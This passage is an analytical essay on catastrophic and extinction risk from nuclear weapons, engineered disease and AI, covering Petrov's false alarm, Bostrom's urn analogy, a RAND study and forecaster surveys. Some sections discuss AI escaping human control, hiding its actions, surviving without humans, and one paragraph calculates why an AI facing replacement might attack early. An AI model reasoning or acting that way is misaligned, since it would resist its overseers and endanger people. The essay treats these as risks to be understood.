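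The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, because his job was to report attacks, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for the radar as well. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when both sides were expecting the worst. American warning systems had also produced false alarms. In November 1979, computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms.

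People caught the error in time in each case, which may be evidence of luck or of safeguards that work. The incidents show more clearly that a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent. A satellite that mistakes sunlight for a missile has no intelligence, yet it could have helped start a war if people had trusted it. SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far countries are building AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons. An AI in such a system could be much more intelligent than Petrov's satellites and still make the same kind of mistake, perhaps too quickly for someone like Petrov to question it.

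### Why destroying is often easier than building or defending

It took masons nearly two centuries to build most of Notre-Dame in Paris. In 2019 a fire destroyed the roof and spire in an evening, and repairs took more than five years. Most complicated things work only when nearly all their parts do, so there are far more ways to break them than to make them. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that it works is

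0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Someone who wants to stop the machine needs to break only one part and can choose the weakest.

Defenders have to block every route an attacker tries. If an attacker tries 20 routes and the defender has an independent 95 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker will get through at least one about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The defender may need to be much more skilled than the attacker just to have an even chance of blocking them all.

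Defence sometimes has the advantage. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and a vaccination campaign wiped it out for far less than the disease was costing. Defence is also easier when a system has spare parts. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to destroy every surviving community. If 1,000 isolated communities each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, independently of one another, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Civilisation has less of this protection because its cities depend on one another for food, fuel and power. Someone with the right weapons could therefore bring it down fairly easily and still find it very hard to exterminate the species.

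### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Nuclear weapons require rare materials that are very hard to produce, a fact about physics that people discovered only after they had started looking. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Governments could have tried to ban the materials or suppress the physics, but the secret would probably have got out, and cities might not have lasted long.

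Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, but they can't uninvent a technology once they have it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

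Bostrom attributes the danger to three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, there is no effective way to make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything if they could. The last matters so much because, if one person in ten million would use a city-destroying weapon, a world of 8.2 billion people contains about 820 such people. If only nine heads of government have these weapons, and they are no more murderous than average, the chance that any of them is such a person is less than one in a million.

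The people with the bombs would need little intelligence in this scenario, because the discovery has made the bombs easy to build. Critics have concentrated on Bostrom's remedies, which include very extensive surveillance and a strong form of global government. Bostrom recognises that a government with those powers could itself become a catastrophe. That is a good reason for caution about the remedies, but it doesn't show that there are no catastrophic discoveries left to make.

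### Why extinction is much harder

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the human species. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

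They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered and because the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that an AI could probably bring about diseases that killed nearly everyone they reached. But the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves once they knew what was happening, or kill them some other way.

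Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, such as the polar regions. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that an enormous secret programme to produce them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This fits the calculation about isolated communities. Distant communities have roughly independent chances of surviving bombs, which strike one place at a time, but a change to the atmosphere affects them all.

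An AI would need four things to succeed, according to the study:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are dead.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four. Only the third is mainly a matter of intelligence. The first is a motive, the second is access, and the fourth depends on robots, power stations and spare parts. A very intelligent AI might use the third to get the second and fourth, which is the looser claim about power, but the study gives no reason to think this would be quick or easy.

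Catastrophe requires much less than extinction. An AI could destroy the society it depended on without the fourth ability, and a false alarm might cause a catastrophe without the first. Although Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, a nuclear war could.

Overall, the study concludes that extinction through AI would be immensely difficult but not impossible. Vermeer adds that we "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves", though he also says nuclear war would probably not kill everyone.

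The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that an AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods, and that it could also take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any period. The reply argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants.

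The general point is right, but the Dutch figure is misleading. The Netherlands surrendered to a large army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of how much force the Germans needed. The Dutch also expected most of their families to survive the occupation, and they might have fought much longer against an enemy they expected to exterminate them. Still, the reply shows that RAND's study can't settle the whole question of AI risk, since permanently losing control could be a disaster even if nobody died.

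Forecasters also draw a sharp line between catastrophe and extinction. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a Lancet commission on threats to health put the risk of extinction this century from nuclear war and from malicious use of AI at "non-zero". Its figures come from a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The full results, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, include catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

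| Median estimate for 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.1% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters seem to think that about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in five AI catastrophes, though these ratios are rough because they come from dividing one median by another. One would expect this difference if AI, unlike fallout, can pursue survivors. The AI figures are also old, since most participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and forecasters have underestimated AI's progress since then. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, now puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

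A catastrophe could still lead to extinction indirectly. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers might end international cooperation and release other weapons, including biological ones, while destroying the defences against them. Reassuring conclusions about nuclear war also apply only to existing arsenals. In the discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author accepted that more weapons, or different ones, could significantly increase the risk.

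### What AI below superhuman level would add

AI that is no cleverer than people may still affect the risk of catastrophes that people can already cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger made a related argument in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sorts several dozen scenarios by the level of AI involved.

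Their lowest level is narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks and has no plans of its own. It might help people design weapons, run autonomous armies that get out of control, or trigger a nuclear war through a faulty warning system. Next comes "young" AI, at about human level or somewhat above, which might attack people to escape their control or to gain resources. Only the scenarios for "mature" AI involve a superintelligence that has already taken control and pursues the wrong goals. Different dangers dominate at each level, so safety measures for one level may not work at another. The list can't show how likely any scenario is, and adding scenarios is easier than ruling them out, but it does show that much of the risk does not depend on superintelligence.

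Bostrom had written about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths. That is about one person in 800, so many such catastrophes would fall well short of the collapse of civilisation. A decisive advantage probably requires an AI to be good at nearly everything, but an AI might gain a major one by being very good at one thing, such as cyberattack, in a society that depends on vulnerable computers.

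The intelligence an AI needs to gain a major advantage over people depends on how exposed they are. Less is needed whenever people connect another power grid or weapon to software that an AI can reach. If AI improves gradually, the first system able to cause a catastrophe will probably be barely able to, and may be far from superintelligent.

An AI with its own goals might attack before it could be sure of winning, because people may replace it or a rival may get ahead while it waits. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of success now and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years, but has only a 10 per cent chance of still being in operation by then. Waiting gives it a 9 per cent chance overall, so it would do better to act at once. Such an attack would usually fail, but it could still kill many people.

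AI's most immediate effect may be on human attackers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that mass killing takes both ability and motive, and that few people have had both. Someone who could start a plague is probably a highly trained scientist with a good career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A violent loner rarely has the training. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the scientist's ability.

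He mentions some exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who entered Harvard at 16. Kaczynski's home-made bombs killed three people over 17 years. In 2015 a German co-pilot of no unusual ability killed 149 others in a few minutes by crashing an airliner into a mountain. The comparison illustrates how much access can matter. Aum Shinrikyo had motive, money and scientists, but it too fell far short of its aims.

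Suppose that 10,000 people have the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that one in a million would want to, whatever their training. The expected number with both is

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

Suppose that without AI, the expected number of people both willing and able to cause a catastrophe is 0.01. It would be lower if able people are less murderous than average, as Amodei thinks. Now suppose AI offers expert advice to 100 million people, of whom 100 want to cause a catastrophe. Even if only one in 1,000 of those could get the materials and do the practical work, the expected number would rise tenfold, to 0.1. This would not require AI to make anyone a genius or to know more than experts already do. The size of the increase depends mostly on the practical step, where the evidence that AI helps is still weak and mostly comes from older models.

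Other additions come from numbers, as Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes, and from replacing soldiers and clerks who might refuse to take part.

### Why surviving so far is weak reassurance

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That record is a reasonable argument against alarm, and it certainly counts against very high estimates of the risk, but it is short. Rival states have faced each other with nuclear weapons for only 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war is calculated in the same way as the chance that a ban lasts when it might fail in any year.

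| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of none in the next 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | less than 1 in a million |
| 1% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 74% |

Survival so far makes a 5 per cent yearly risk hard to believe. It barely distinguishes between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, because 77 years without full-scale nuclear war are only about twice as likely at the lower figure, yet the two figures have very different consequences over three centuries. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on whether people could eat maple leaf concentrate if the sky went dark, cites two models that put the chance of such a war at about 1 per cent a year. That estimate deserves little weight, but the historical record can't rule it out.

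Survivorship bias probably has only a small effect on the record for nuclear war. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to keep the record, but even in Xia's worst case, billions of people would have survived.

Karnofsky uses history better when he argues that civilisation has lasted for thousands of years, so natural disasters rarely threaten it. Asteroids and volcanoes were as dangerous in Roman times as they are now, but the dangers that people create keep changing. This makes 77 years without catastrophe, with between two and nine nuclear powers, a poor guide to a future with more such powers, faster warning systems or weapons that a small group could make.

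Deterrence works between governments that can identify their attacker and fear retaliation. It would do little to stop a cult that welcomed the end of the world, or someone who released a disease anonymously. An AI that cared about its own survival might be deterred by threats to the data centres it depended on, but one that did not would be as hard to deter as the cult. People may have survived so far because few had the means to cause a catastrophe and most of those few had something to lose. If so, making the means easier to get would remove part of that protection, however intelligent the people or machines that got them.

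Jesse Prinz's point about human self-destruction counts against the forecast only if the disaster comes before AI reaches the level of top experts and then stops research for centuries. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a nuclear war sometime in the next 300 years is about 95 per cent likely, but it may well come after AI has reached that level. Whatever the timing, his point counts against the claim that intelligence decides how much harm AI can do, because the dangers he describes already exist and the people who created them were no cleverer than we are.
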